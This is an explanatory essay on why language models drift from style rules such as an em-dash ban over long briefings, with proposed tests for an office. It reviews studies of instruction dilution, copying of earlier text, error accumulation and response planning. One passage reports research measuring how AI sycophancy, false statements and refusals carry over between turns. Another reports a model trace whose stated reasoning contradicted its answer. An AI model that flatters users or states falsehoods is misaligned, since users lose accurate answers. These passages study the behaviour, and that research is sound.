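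Kruthof acknowledges that the restatement test cannot show how much weight a rule had while the model was writing the proposal. The rules are still in the input, and a question about them directs the model's attention to them, so a correct answer shows only that the model can find a rule when asked. DriftBench therefore rules out forgetting in the strict sense, but not dilution. If a rule has lost influence, a reminder such as the pauses for reflection should help. The pauses lowered Qwen3 235B's rate from 55% to 36% but left Llama 3.3 70B's almost unchanged, at 92%.

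A model can also remember a rule, try to follow it and fail. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one lasting rule per conversation and tested it after 3 to 12 turns. Of the 875 responses, 79 broke the rule, and in 70 of those cases the model could still state it. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures. The success rate was 91% after three turns and 90% after twelve. In a follow-up without Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations ran to 50 turns, at which point the models recalled every rule about numbers but followed only 79% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the response, so the models probably miscounted.

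### A test for the briefing

The dash ban is the best rule for testing whether the instruction has lost its influence, because a program can check it and following it requires no counting. The office needs a model or service that lets it supply the beginning of a response.

1. Generate briefings with and without the ban and plot the dashes by position. Continue only if the gap between the two curves narrows towards the end.
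2. Take several finished briefings, remove any dashes by hand, and cut each one after sentence 10, 30 and 50. Give the model the same opening text under both versions of the request and have it write the next five sentences, many times over.
3. Repeat the runs from sentence 50 under the request with the ban, adding a reminder of the ban just before the model continues. As a placebo, use an equally long reminder about something else, such as British spelling.
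4. In a copy of the conversation, ask the model to list the five rules.

If the service reports token probabilities, the second step needs far fewer samples. At each point where a dash could plausibly come next, the office can calculate

influence = ln( p(dash without the ban) / p(dash with the ban) )

A value of 0 means that the ban makes no difference there, and a drop in the value from sentence 10 to sentence 50 means that the ban's influence is fading.

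| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The ban works at sentence 10 but not at 50, and only the reminder of the ban helps | The ban has lost influence |
| The ban makes little difference even at sentence 10 | It was weak from the start |
| The model can't list the ban | The ban is no longer accessible, perhaps because software cut the start of the conversation |
| The ban works equally well at all three points | Something in the model's own drafts causes the late dashes |

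The last result is possible because the second step uses text without dashes, whereas in an ordinary briefing the model may already have written one or two.

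## Testing whether the model is following its own earlier text

By the middle of a briefing, most of the text a model is continuing is its own. If sentence 12 contains an em dash, the briefing now resembles the work of writers who use em dashes, and those writers usually use more. A model trained on next-token prediction learns to continue such patterns. This tendency can also help a model follow a rule, as when a few French sentences keep it writing in French.

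Wan, Cao and colleagues found a possible sign of such copying in attention weights (*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, 2026). When a model wrote a new reply, each token attended unusually strongly to tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier replies. Periodically clearing most of the conversation history raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight multi-turn tasks from 54% to 69%. But this also shortens the input, so the gain doesn't prove that copying was the problem.

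### What one lapse does to a briefing

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of using a dash in a sentence if the previous sentence had none, and a 50% chance if the previous sentence had one. The table compares this model with one whose chance is always 1%.

| | No carryover | Carryover |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings without a dash | 55% | 55% |
| Sentences with a dash, average over all briefings | 0.60 | 1.16 |
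| Sentences with a dash, average over briefings that have any | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Carryover doesn't change the share of briefings without dashes, because it can't begin until the model has written a dash. In the earlier example, clustering raised that share to 73%, but there the average number of dashes was held fixed. Stopping this kind of carryover wouldn't help an office that rejects every briefing with a dash, but an office that corrects dashes by hand would have about half as many to correct.

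Carryover from one sentence to the next doesn't cause a long decline in adherence either. The chance of a dash rises from 1% in the first sentence to nearly 2% by the fifth and then stays there. Adherence would keep falling only if the effects of earlier lapses accumulated.

### An instruction against a pattern

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how much contrary text it takes to override an instruction. Each conversation began with a standing instruction, such as to translate every question into Russian. The researchers then scripted between 1 and 50 turns in which the assistant did something else, such as translate into French. Finally, the model wrote its own answer to a new question, and a program or judge model recorded whether it followed the instruction or the pattern.

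The experiment covered 13 models at 12 history lengths, with 35 conversations for each combination of model, instruction and length. Five of the 16 instructions required a fixed phrase, such as "USA" when the scripted answers were all "EU". Eight required a full response that used a certain language, programming language or persona, or that expressed a like or dislike of being helpful. The other three were follow-ups that only three models received.

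| Model | Adherence, fixed phrases | Adherence, full responses | Scripted turns before adherence on full responses fell to 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 32% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% | 43 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% | 1 |
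| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% | 6 |

These averages overstate adherence in long histories because half of the tested lengths were eight turns or fewer. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 57% on full responses but almost never followed the instruction after 50 scripted turns.

Models followed an instruction to say a fixed phrase more often when the phrase agreed with their training. They kept saying "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and "I hate being helpful" in 18%. For "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", the figures were 33% and 23%. Much of the difference came from Claude Opus 4.6, which kept saying the agreeable or true phrases in 87% of trials and their opposites in 6%. The effect was less consistent for full responses, where Kimi K2 was 51 points better at expressing a dislike of helpfulness than a liking for it.

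Most models also kept following the instruction longer when they had to write full responses. Camassa and Shiller used the follow-up instructions to find out why. One asked models to sort questions into "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces one-word answers. Models did about as badly on it as on fixed phrases. Another asked for a few sentences of random facts, which vary even if the model ignores the question, and GPT-5.2 followed it in 79% to 94% of trials. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output protects against copying. That fits the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3 27B, but Llama 3.3 70B did worse on random facts (51% and 73%) than on sorting (93%).

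**General capability.** Qwen3 235B is far larger than Gemma-3 12B but followed fixed-phrase instructions much less often. Across all 13 models, adherence on fixed phrases did not correlate significantly with scores on IFBench or on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Adherence on full responses had a correlation of 0.55 with IFBench, but with so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.85. Capability may therefore still matter, but a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a contrary pattern, so the office has to test that separately.

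Asking a model whether it will follow an instruction isn't a good substitute for testing it. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials and then did so in 93%. Asking also changed how some models behaved, raising GPT-5.2's adherence by 23 points and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27.

**Training and reasoning.** Camassa and Shiller tested OLMo 3.1 32B at three stages of training. After instruction tuning alone, it followed 4% of full-response instructions. Preference training raised that to 22%, and reinforcement learning with program checks did not raise it further. Reasoning had a larger effect on how often models followed these instructions, raising GPT-5.2 from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 70B from 4% to 60%. But in one trace, Hermes-4 reasoned that every answer should be "USA" and then answered "EU".

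Another Hermes-4 trace suggests a different interpretation of the whole experiment. It states that the user asked for Russian and received French, and concludes that the user must have wanted French. This inference has some basis, since the user had kept asking questions without complaint. When Camassa and Shiller told six models that the earlier answers were scripted, five of them followed the instruction more often, but Gemma-3 27B still did so in only 35% of trials. Misreading the user's wishes is therefore probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. It should matter less when a model writes a briefing, because the user has no chance to object between sentences.

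### How well one turn predicts the next

Scripted histories show what a model does after many lapses, but not how often its own lapses lead to more. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked at histories that the models had mostly written themselves. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset, and labelled every answer for one behaviour: a false statement, a refusal, or sycophancy (bending an answer to suit the user). Their measure of persistence, minus 1, equals

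carryover = P(behaviour | it occurred in the last turn) − P(behaviour | it did not)

Carryover averaged 31 percentage points across three open-weight models. It was nearly 60 points for refusals and about 12 for false statements. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were not tested on refusals, it ranged from −1 to 40 points.

Some of this carryover comes from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues arranged them so that each resembled the one before, and a run of dangerous requests will produce a run of refusals even from a model that ignores its history. When they shuffled the questions, average carryover fell to 6 points. They take this to mean that carryover needs a coherent topic, but the similarity of neighbouring questions in the original order would explain the drop just as well.

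A better comparison is to ask the model the same question after different conversation histories. Simhi and colleagues did this for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and their figures imply a carryover of 3 to 20 points, or about 10 on average. This is evidence that the last turn influences the next one, but the effect is much smaller than the headline figure. In the main experiment, the last turn was by far the best predictor, and the two turns before it added little. None of the three behaviours is a style rule, and a model might repeat a dash more or less readily than a refusal.

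### Errors planted in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length. They gave models a list that matched common words to whole numbers. In each turn, the user supplied a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. They scored each turn only on whether the model added correctly to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't count again.

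The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from its length. If accuracy drops further as the share of errors rises, the errors caused the further drop.

Both effects appeared, but model size affected them differently. With a correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were almost as accurate at turn 100 as at the start. With errors in the history, they became less accurate, and more errors made them worse. The chance of an error therefore grows as errors accumulate, whereas the snowballing argument assumes a constant rate. A larger model may be better at continuing whatever pattern it finds, including a pattern of errors.

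Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to give correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason afresh on each turn, and their reasoning didn't refer to earlier totals.

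Reasoning gives less protection when the earlier text is an attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution written by another model and told them to check it before solving the problem. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy fell from 51% to 18%. GPT-5's fell by about three percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about two. In a number puzzle, the open-weight models' new solutions resembled the wrong one in structure, even when the researchers told the models in the prompt that it was wrong.

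A briefing seems closer to this case than to the running total. The model can't ignore sentences 1 to 30 when it writes sentence 31, because the new sentence has to follow from them. A model that reasons only once, before the briefing begins, also has no later reasoning step in which to detect a dash in sentence 12.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed earlier text instead of planting errors in it. They had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real ChatGPT conversations, and a judge model found that 14% of its replies wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. In the most common type, with 39 cases, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the 96 cases they retested recurred, so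 length alone wasn't the cause. But this result was partly guaranteed, because without the earlier replies there was nothing to carry over.

### Evidence that drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that long conversations don't get steadily worse, even though we might expect them to if each lapse makes the next more likely. In one of their tasks, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns while the user asked for a more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, and so on. The model's rules were much like the briefing's and required exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. In the other task, models played customers of a shop or an airline.

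Dongre and colleagues measured drift as the divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. The divergence fluctuated around a level that differed from model to model, with no lasting rise. In the customer task, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's scores by 16% to 27%, from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

The reminders are the more useful result. The evidence for a stable level is weaker than it looks, partly because of how the researchers tested for it. They fitted the line

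Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ

where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t, and took a negative b as a sign that some force pulls the model back after it strays. But if the divergence at each turn were random noise around a fixed average μ, the expected change would be μ − Dₜ, which gives b = −1 without any such force. Their estimate for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05. In the rewriting task, reminders also slightly raised that model's estimated level, from 14.8 to 15.7.

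The measure could miss the effect of earlier lapses because GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation history as the model under test. If those lapses shift both models in the same direction, the divergence between them won't grow. A stable level can also be poor, as a score of 2.8 out of 5 suggests.

### What would reconcile the results

Carryover and a stable level are compatible. Let p be the chance of a lapse after a clean sentence and c the carryover from one sentence to the next. The lapse rate then settles at

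p / (1 − c)

The rate settles about 45% above p with a carryover of 31 points, the headline average from Simhi and colleagues, and about 11% above p with the 10 points from their better comparison. In both cases the rate would stop rising within a few sentences, so a graph of eight turns would look flat.

The experiments with scripted histories show that lapses can also compound, since adherence kept falling as contrary turns or wrong totals accumulated. But a model that seldom lapses never produces 50 lapses in a row on its own. The same model could keep a low lapse rate when its history begins without lapses and a high one when it begins with many. If so, the results conflict mainly because the experiments started from different histories. Dongre and colleagues let models start from their own first answers, while Camassa and Shiller started them after a long run of disobedient turns.

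It's harder to say which case a briefing resembles, because its sentences vary, like the full responses that most models handled better, but a dash is the same token every time, like the fixed phrases that they readily copied. None of these experiments inserted a style-rule violation within a single response.

### Planting and removing a dash

The office has to edit the text for this test. Comparing briefings that happen to have an early dash with those that don't would have the same problem as the similar questions, because some topics may lead to more dashes throughout. As in the test of the instruction's influence, the office needs a model or service that accepts the beginning of a response.

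1. Take about 20 finished briefings without dashes, on different topics, and cut each after sentence 20.
2. Make five versions of each opening: unchanged, with a dash in sentence 5, with a dash in sentence 20, with dashes in six sentences, and with a placebo edit that swaps a comma in sentence 20 for brackets or a semicolon. Change only punctuation.
3. Have the model write the next ten sentences under the full request, including the ban, and record whether they contain a dash. Don't count the planted ones.
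4. Take other briefings in which the model wrote a dash early on. Continue each from the same point twice, once as it stands and once with the dash replaced by a comma.

The office needs about 140 continuations of each version, or seven per briefing, to detect a rise from 5% to 15% in the share that contain a dash. It needs somewhat more if results vary a lot between briefings. If the service reports token probabilities, using them would again reduce the number.

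| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A planted dash leads to more dashes and the placebo edit doesn't | The model is following its earlier text |
| A dash in sentence 20 has an effect but one in sentence 5 doesn't | The effect is brief, so the lapse rate should level off |
| Six dashes have an effect but one doesn't | Occasional slips do little harm, but a bad start does |
| No version differs from the unchanged one | The late dashes have another cause |

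If the service won't accept the beginning of a response, the office can request the briefing one section per turn and edit the earlier sections in the conversation history. This changes the task, because the model begins a new response each turn and perhaps gets another chance to reason.

The same method works for tone, with a planted sarcastic sentence instead of the dash. The judge should then see only the new sentences, because otherwise it may give the continuation a lower score for the planted sentence.

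## Whether next-token training is to blame

Training models to predict one token at a time may explain both why an instruction's influence fades and why models tend to copy earlier text. Critics of this training claim that errors accumulate over a long text, that training doesn't teach the model how to make early choices, and that looking ahead takes more computation than a model has. Each claim leads to different predictions for the briefing's five rules.

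### What the chain rule guarantees

Because of the chain rule, writing one token at a time doesn't in itself rule anything out. Take a distribution that contains only briefings that keep all five rules. If s is the text so far and a is a possible next token, then

P(a | s) = P(texts that begin with s, then a) / P(texts that begin with s)

A model that used these ratios would produce a compliant briefing every time.

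In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) extend this to energy-based models, which give each complete text a single score and convert the scores into probabilities. They prove that every energy-based model has an equivalent next-token model and vice versa, so scoring whole texts can't express anything that next-token probabilities can't.

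The chain rule guarantees only that the right probabilities exist. Training may not find them, and a network may not be able to compute them in the time it has for each token.

### Errors that pile up

The best-known criticism concerns errors during writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan find versions of it in several places, including a 2024 lecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The arithmetic is the same as for dashes in sentences. With an independent error rate of e per token, a text of L tokens is free of errors with probability

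(1 − e)^L

With e = 0.01, about 87% of 200-token texts contain an error, and only one 1,600-token briefing in ten million has none.

Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in most of Eliav's essays, so far fewer than 1% of its tokens must break a rule. If "wrong" meant "breaks a rule" and 1% of tokens were wrong, no model could write the briefing. A model that puts a dash in one sentence in 100 breaks the dash rule at only about one token in 2,700. The formula is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on what counts as an error.

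It also spreads the risk evenly over all tokens. In a 2024 paper on multi-token prediction that HackerNoon reposted, Gloeckle and colleagues note that some token choices affect the rest of a text much more than others. If a rule depends on a few such choices, a longer text needn't be riskier. This applies to the briefing's ending, which depends mostly on its first and last sentences, but not to the dash ban, because every new sentence is another chance to use one.

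A model can also make up for some errors later. If it writes a long first section, it can still meet the word limit by writing a shorter second one. But a dash stays in the text unless the model or some other software can go back and remove it. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a model with a small error rate at each token may have learned the task well, in which case a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct the output. Such a program can't help if the model never learned which token to choose.

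The formula also doesn't explain where the error rate comes from. Blondel and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the number of examples needed to learn by imitation doesn't have to grow with the length of the sequence. Teacher forcing is a form of imitation, so longer texts don't necessarily need more training examples to reach the same reliability, which weakens the objection to next-token training based on length alone.

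### A puzzle that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan's own criticism is about learning. They designed a small puzzle, the path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one central point. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. For example:

- Connections: 1→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→1, 7→5, 3→9
- Start: 7
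- Goal: 8
- Answer: 7, 5, 1, 8

The only choice is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 5. This is easy to decide by working backwards from the goal, since 8 comes after 1, 1 comes after 5, and 5 comes after 7.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. When it has to predict the 1, it has the correct 5 in its input, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 5. It can predict the 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

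Once the model has learned the lookup, training on the later tokens no longer helps it learn to work backwards. Only the first step still requires that method, and a single token provides very little guidance. Suppose the method has five steps and the model could use any of ten operations at each. There are then 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct steps predicts the first token no better than a guess. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, after the model has perfected the lookup, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones), which is notoriously hard for such networks.

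Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two models from scratch, a small Transformer and a Mamba model (a different architecture), and fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2. They used up to 200,000 examples and tested each model on new graphs of the same shape. The models fitted nearly all their training data but did no better on new graphs than choosing a path at random, which gives 50% accuracy with two paths and 20% with five.

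Further tests supported their explanation:

- When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that path to its end nearly every time, even if it led away from the goal.
- When they supplied the correct first step, accuracy stayed high even on paths of 40 steps, so errors piling up weren't the problem.
- When they trained models to write the path backwards, from goal to start, accuracy rose sharply, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task.
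- When they replaced the answer's earlier tokens with a dummy token during training, which makes the lookup impossible, models solved some of the easier graphs. On most graphs, this training was too hard for the models to fit even the training data.

### From the puzzle to prose

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories could suffer in the same way. If a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution, its author has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. A model in training can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory it has been given, so it may never learn to plan them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

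In the later paper *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) reproduced the failure on graphs with only nine points, but also found several small changes that let the same kind of model learn the task. One was to list the connections within each path in order, while still mixing them with connections from other paths. Another was to hide or replace some of the answer's earlier tokens during training. When a token is missing, the model has to follow two or more connections at once, which gives it practice on a smaller version of the full problem.

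Frydenlund calls the original claim about next-token training, and the conjecture about stories, "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". This seems right about the broad claim that next-token training can't teach a model to look ahead. But hiding earlier tokens removes part of what teacher forcing provides, so its success also supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis. The changes worked less well as graphs grew, and even the largest graphs had only five paths of up to 15 points.

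It isn't clear that the order of writing is the underlying problem either. In Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a model that can use text on both sides of each token solved the task consistently, but Frydenlund couldn't fully explain why.

Foresight should be easier to learn from prose than from the puzzle. The labels in a graph are random numbers, and the goal is the only part of the answer that indicates the right first step. Real documents contain outlines, abstracts and introductions that describe what comes later, and these give a model some practice in connecting an early sentence to a distant one. Ordinary text is therefore probably more like Frydenlund's modified puzzles than the original, though neither set of experiments tested this.

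The shortcut could still matter for instructions. Suppose a model is training on a good response to a request that bans em dashes. After a few dozen clean sentences, it can predict the text well without using the ban. Only the first few sentences strongly train it to connect the ban with the punctuation. A model that learned this way would follow the rule while its text stayed clean and become less reliable after a slip. We would expect the same from a model that copies its earlier text.

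A similar shortcut could affect length. In a 1,200-word training example, the last paragraph usually reads like a conclusion, so the model can predict the end of the text from the wording without counting. When the model generates its own text, no author has paced it to conclude at the requested length. This would fit the result in *LARFT*, where instruction tuning on length examples made models miss the requested length by more. Both applications to instructions are conjectures, and the *LARFT* result could have other causes.

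### The cost of looking ahead exactly

Even a perfectly trained model has to compute each probability. If s is the text so far and a is a possible next token, the exact probability of a, given that the finished text will keep a rule, is

P(a | s, rule kept) = P(a | s) · P(rule kept | s, a) / P(rule kept | s)

The term P(rule kept | s, a) is the total probability of all the continuations that keep the rule.

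For a small example, take a language with two tokens, H for a heading and S for a sentence. Every text has three tokens, and the rule is to include exactly one heading. The model starts with H half the time. If it does, each later token is H with probability 0.9, and otherwise each later token is H with probability 0.5. Three texts keep the rule:

| Text | Probability without the rule | Exact probability under the rule | Probability if software only blocks violations |
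|---|---|---|---|
| H S S | 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.005 | 2% | 50% |
| S H S | 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.125 | 49% | 25% |
| S S H | 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.125 | 49% | 25% |

The three probabilities in the second column add up to 0.255, and dividing each by that total gives the third column. Under the rule, the model should start with a heading only 2% of the time, because a text that starts with one will almost always contain another.

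The last column shows the results when software blocks a token only if it would make the rule impossible to follow. Every text follows the rule, but half start with a heading, and in those texts the software then has to force two sentences that the model would almost never have written. The equivalent in the briefing would be software that cuts the text off at word 1,300, in the middle of an argument.

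*Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) explains that ordinary next-token models need relatively little computation because each step requires a sum over only the vocabulary, while a model that scores whole texts needs a sum over all possible texts. There are only eight possible texts with two tokens and three positions, but 10 to the power 8,000 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 1,600.

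Simpler models can avoid this problem. A model that considers only the last two words, for example, can reuse the same calculation for every opening that ends in those words. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) explains that this doesn't work for neural language models, because their internal state depends on all the preceding words, so each opening leads to its own set of possible continuations.

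Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that no general shortcut is likely to exist. They construct a model that writes a random solution to a logic puzzle, then stops if the solution is correct or adds one more token if it isn't. The probability of the shorter text is then the share of possible solutions that are correct. Calculating it exactly means counting the correct solutions, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to do that for such puzzles in general, so the calculation can be intractable even for a rule as simple as an exact length.

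Pachet and Roy's proof doesn't establish their claim that this explains why models often miss a syllable count by one. The proof concerns exact probabilities in the worst case, for a fixed model built to encode a hard puzzle. The office needs only one good briefing, not a method that produces each compliant briefing with exactly the right probability. A writer with 200 words of leeway can usually finish within the required length without considering every possible ending. A model trained on requests with length rules can also learn to estimate how a text is likely to end without adding up the probabilities of every continuation.

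*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) considers texts that consist of a logic puzzle followed by a correct solution. Checking such a text is easy, but to write the first symbol of the solution, a model must determine whether a correct solution can start with that symbol. The paper proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no next-token model of reasonable size can do this for all puzzles, however much data it trains on.

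Energy-based models can represent these texts because they only have to score a finished text, but sampling from them is slow. The other option is to have the model write hidden text before the visible answer, much as current models write a reasoning section. Lin and colleagues show that hidden text gives no extra power if it comes after the answer. The briefing's rules are much easier to satisfy than a hard logic puzzle, so this theorem doesn't imply that a model must fail them. But it does give a reason to expect that reasoning helps most with rules that require a search, such as a rule that a poem's lines must fit together.

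**The energy-based reply.** Blondel and colleagues use their equivalence to defend teacher forcing. In a next-token model that matches an energy-based one, each token's score has two parts:

token score = immediate score + value of the possible continuations

In the small example, a continuation follows the rule with probability 0.01 after an opening H and 0.5 after an opening S. The value of each opening token is the logarithm of that probability. Adding the value to the token's score, which is the logarithm of the token's probability under the model, changes the probability of H from the original 50% to the correct 2%.

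Calculating this value directly from an energy-based model takes time that grows exponentially with length. But Blondel and colleagues prove that a model trained on example texts doesn't have to do this calculation, because the predictor with the lowest possible teacher-forcing loss already includes the value of the continuations. In tests with tiny vocabularies and short texts, next-token and energy-based models reached the same minimum loss at nearly the same speed.

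Blondel and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in reaching the minimum of the training objective, not in the objective itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan would probably agree about the minimum, since they argue that training gets stuck on a shortcut before reaching it. The proof also assumes a model that can represent any function, whereas a real network has to estimate the value of all possible futures from the text so far. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

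### Training models to look further ahead

If the problem is that each prediction covers only one token, an obvious remedy is to train the model to predict several upcoming tokens from the same point in the text. Multi-token prediction does this with extra output layers. Developers usually discard these layers after training, so the model still writes one token at a time. Gloeckle and colleagues reported gains from this method on coding benchmarks and small algorithmic tasks.

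Multi-token prediction doesn't reliably solve even the path-star puzzle. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained to predict four tokens at once failed on graphs with five paths of length five. The paper's alternative, which trains a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear, reached perfect accuracy.

Multi-token prediction is often used to make models faster rather than to improve their planning. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (Samragh, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) added it to existing models, which then generated code and mathematics nearly five times as fast with no loss of quality. A developer's statement that a model uses multi-token prediction is therefore not evidence that the model plans better.

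*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a model look ahead while it writes. At a chosen point, the model runs several extra steps, feeding its hidden state back in as input instead of drawing a token. Training compares these steps with the tokens that actually come next, and later steps can revise earlier ones. The model then writes only the next token. The researchers trained two-layer models from scratch on four kinds of puzzle and compared this method with ordinary training and with pause tokens, which give the model extra steps but no targets to predict.

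| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding connections in a graph (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The gains on Sudoku are too large to come from extra computation alone. A 32-layer model with ordinary training reached only 80% on the small Sudoku, and pause tokens didn't help on the large one. The maze result is much weaker, because the gain over ordinary training was six mazes in a test set of about 200.

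The method did little for models that already had ordinary pretraining. On grade-school mathematics, the best result for OLMo 2 1B rose from 38.0% to 39.0% and for Qwen2.5 0.5B from 46.3% to 47.0%. Qwen's Sudoku accuracy didn't improve. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead, which researchers can test more directly by examining the models' internals. Brief fine-tuning may also not be enough to teach the new skill.

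Extra computation often confounds results in this research. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) let a model consult possible continuations before choosing a token. The model outperformed larger ordinary models on several tasks, but they warn that some of the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than the continuations.

Other methods score longer stretches of the model's own output. Lin and colleagues multiplied an ordinary model's probabilities by a learned score for the whole text, which improved text prediction slightly but consistently on three datasets. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that the texts it generates resemble reference texts in their overall statistics. This matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with program checks without needing a checker. None of these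 results measures whether a model keeps a style rule, so they don't show how much changing the objective would help with the briefing.

### What the arguments predict for the briefing

| Rule | If errors pile up | If training teaches shortcuts | If exact look-ahead costs too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| No em dashes | More text means more failures, since a dash is final | Clean text stays clean, but one dash leads to more | Little effect, since avoiding one character needs no foresight |
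| Four headings | Few failures, since there are few places for a heading | The model adds headings where the text seems to need them and loses the total | Little effect on the total, but the sections may divide the subject badly |
| Length | Errors partly cancel | The model stops when the text sounds finished | Abrupt or padded endings near the limits |
| Ending | Few failures, since few choices matter | The answer fits the question, but the question may suit the briefing badly | The same, since a good question depends on text not yet written |
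| Tone | More text means more loaded sentences | Tone continues from the opening, whether good or bad | Slant through omission, since balance depends on the whole text |

The ending is the closest match to the path-star puzzle, but the shortcut does much less damage there. During training, a model can learn to answer an opening question by looking back at it, and it can still do this when it writes. If the hard part is choosing the question, asking the model to settle the final answer before it writes the opening should help, as writing the path backwards did in the puzzle.

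The evidence on headings and length fits the shortcut argument better than the piling-up argument. In Vasileva's tests, adherence to rules about structure fell most as the number of rules grew, even though the texts were too short for errors to accumulate much. But a model that was just bad at counting would show the same pattern.

Next-token pretraining can't fully explain failures on whole-response rules, because the two GLM models in LIFT-Bench got different results even though they differed only in later training. To measure how much of the remaining failure comes from next-token prediction, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models on the same text, one to predict the next token and one to predict further ahead, and have both write the same briefing.

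## Whether models plan a response before writing it

Next-token training doesn't prevent a model from choosing something to write later and preparing for it. Researchers test for this by examining hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each token. Most of the evidence comes from rhyming poems, because the last word of a line is easy to anticipate and check. The planned word in these poems is usually about eight tokens away, whereas the briefing is about 1,600 tokens long.

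### Reading a plan and changing it

One method is probing, in which researchers collect a model's hidden states at an early point, such as the last token of the prompt, and record some property of the response that followed. They then train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the property from the states. If the probe does well on new prompts, the states contain information about text the model hasn't written yet.

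The other method is to change the hidden states and observe what the model writes. Steering adds a vector to a hidden state, and activation patching replaces the state with one from another prompt. If the output changes in the expected way, the altered state has some influence on the output.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6... A probe could predict a number far ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan ahead to write the sequence.

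Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to the word. A model writing "The capital of Texas is" may already represent "Austin", but this isn't backward planning, because it would write "is" whatever the answer. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model could be planning backward, because the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the next word.

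### Predicting a response from its prompt

The broadest probing study is by Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. From the hidden states at the end of the prompt, their probes predicted six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematics solution
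- the animal that would appear in a story
- the multiple-choice answer the model would give after an explanation
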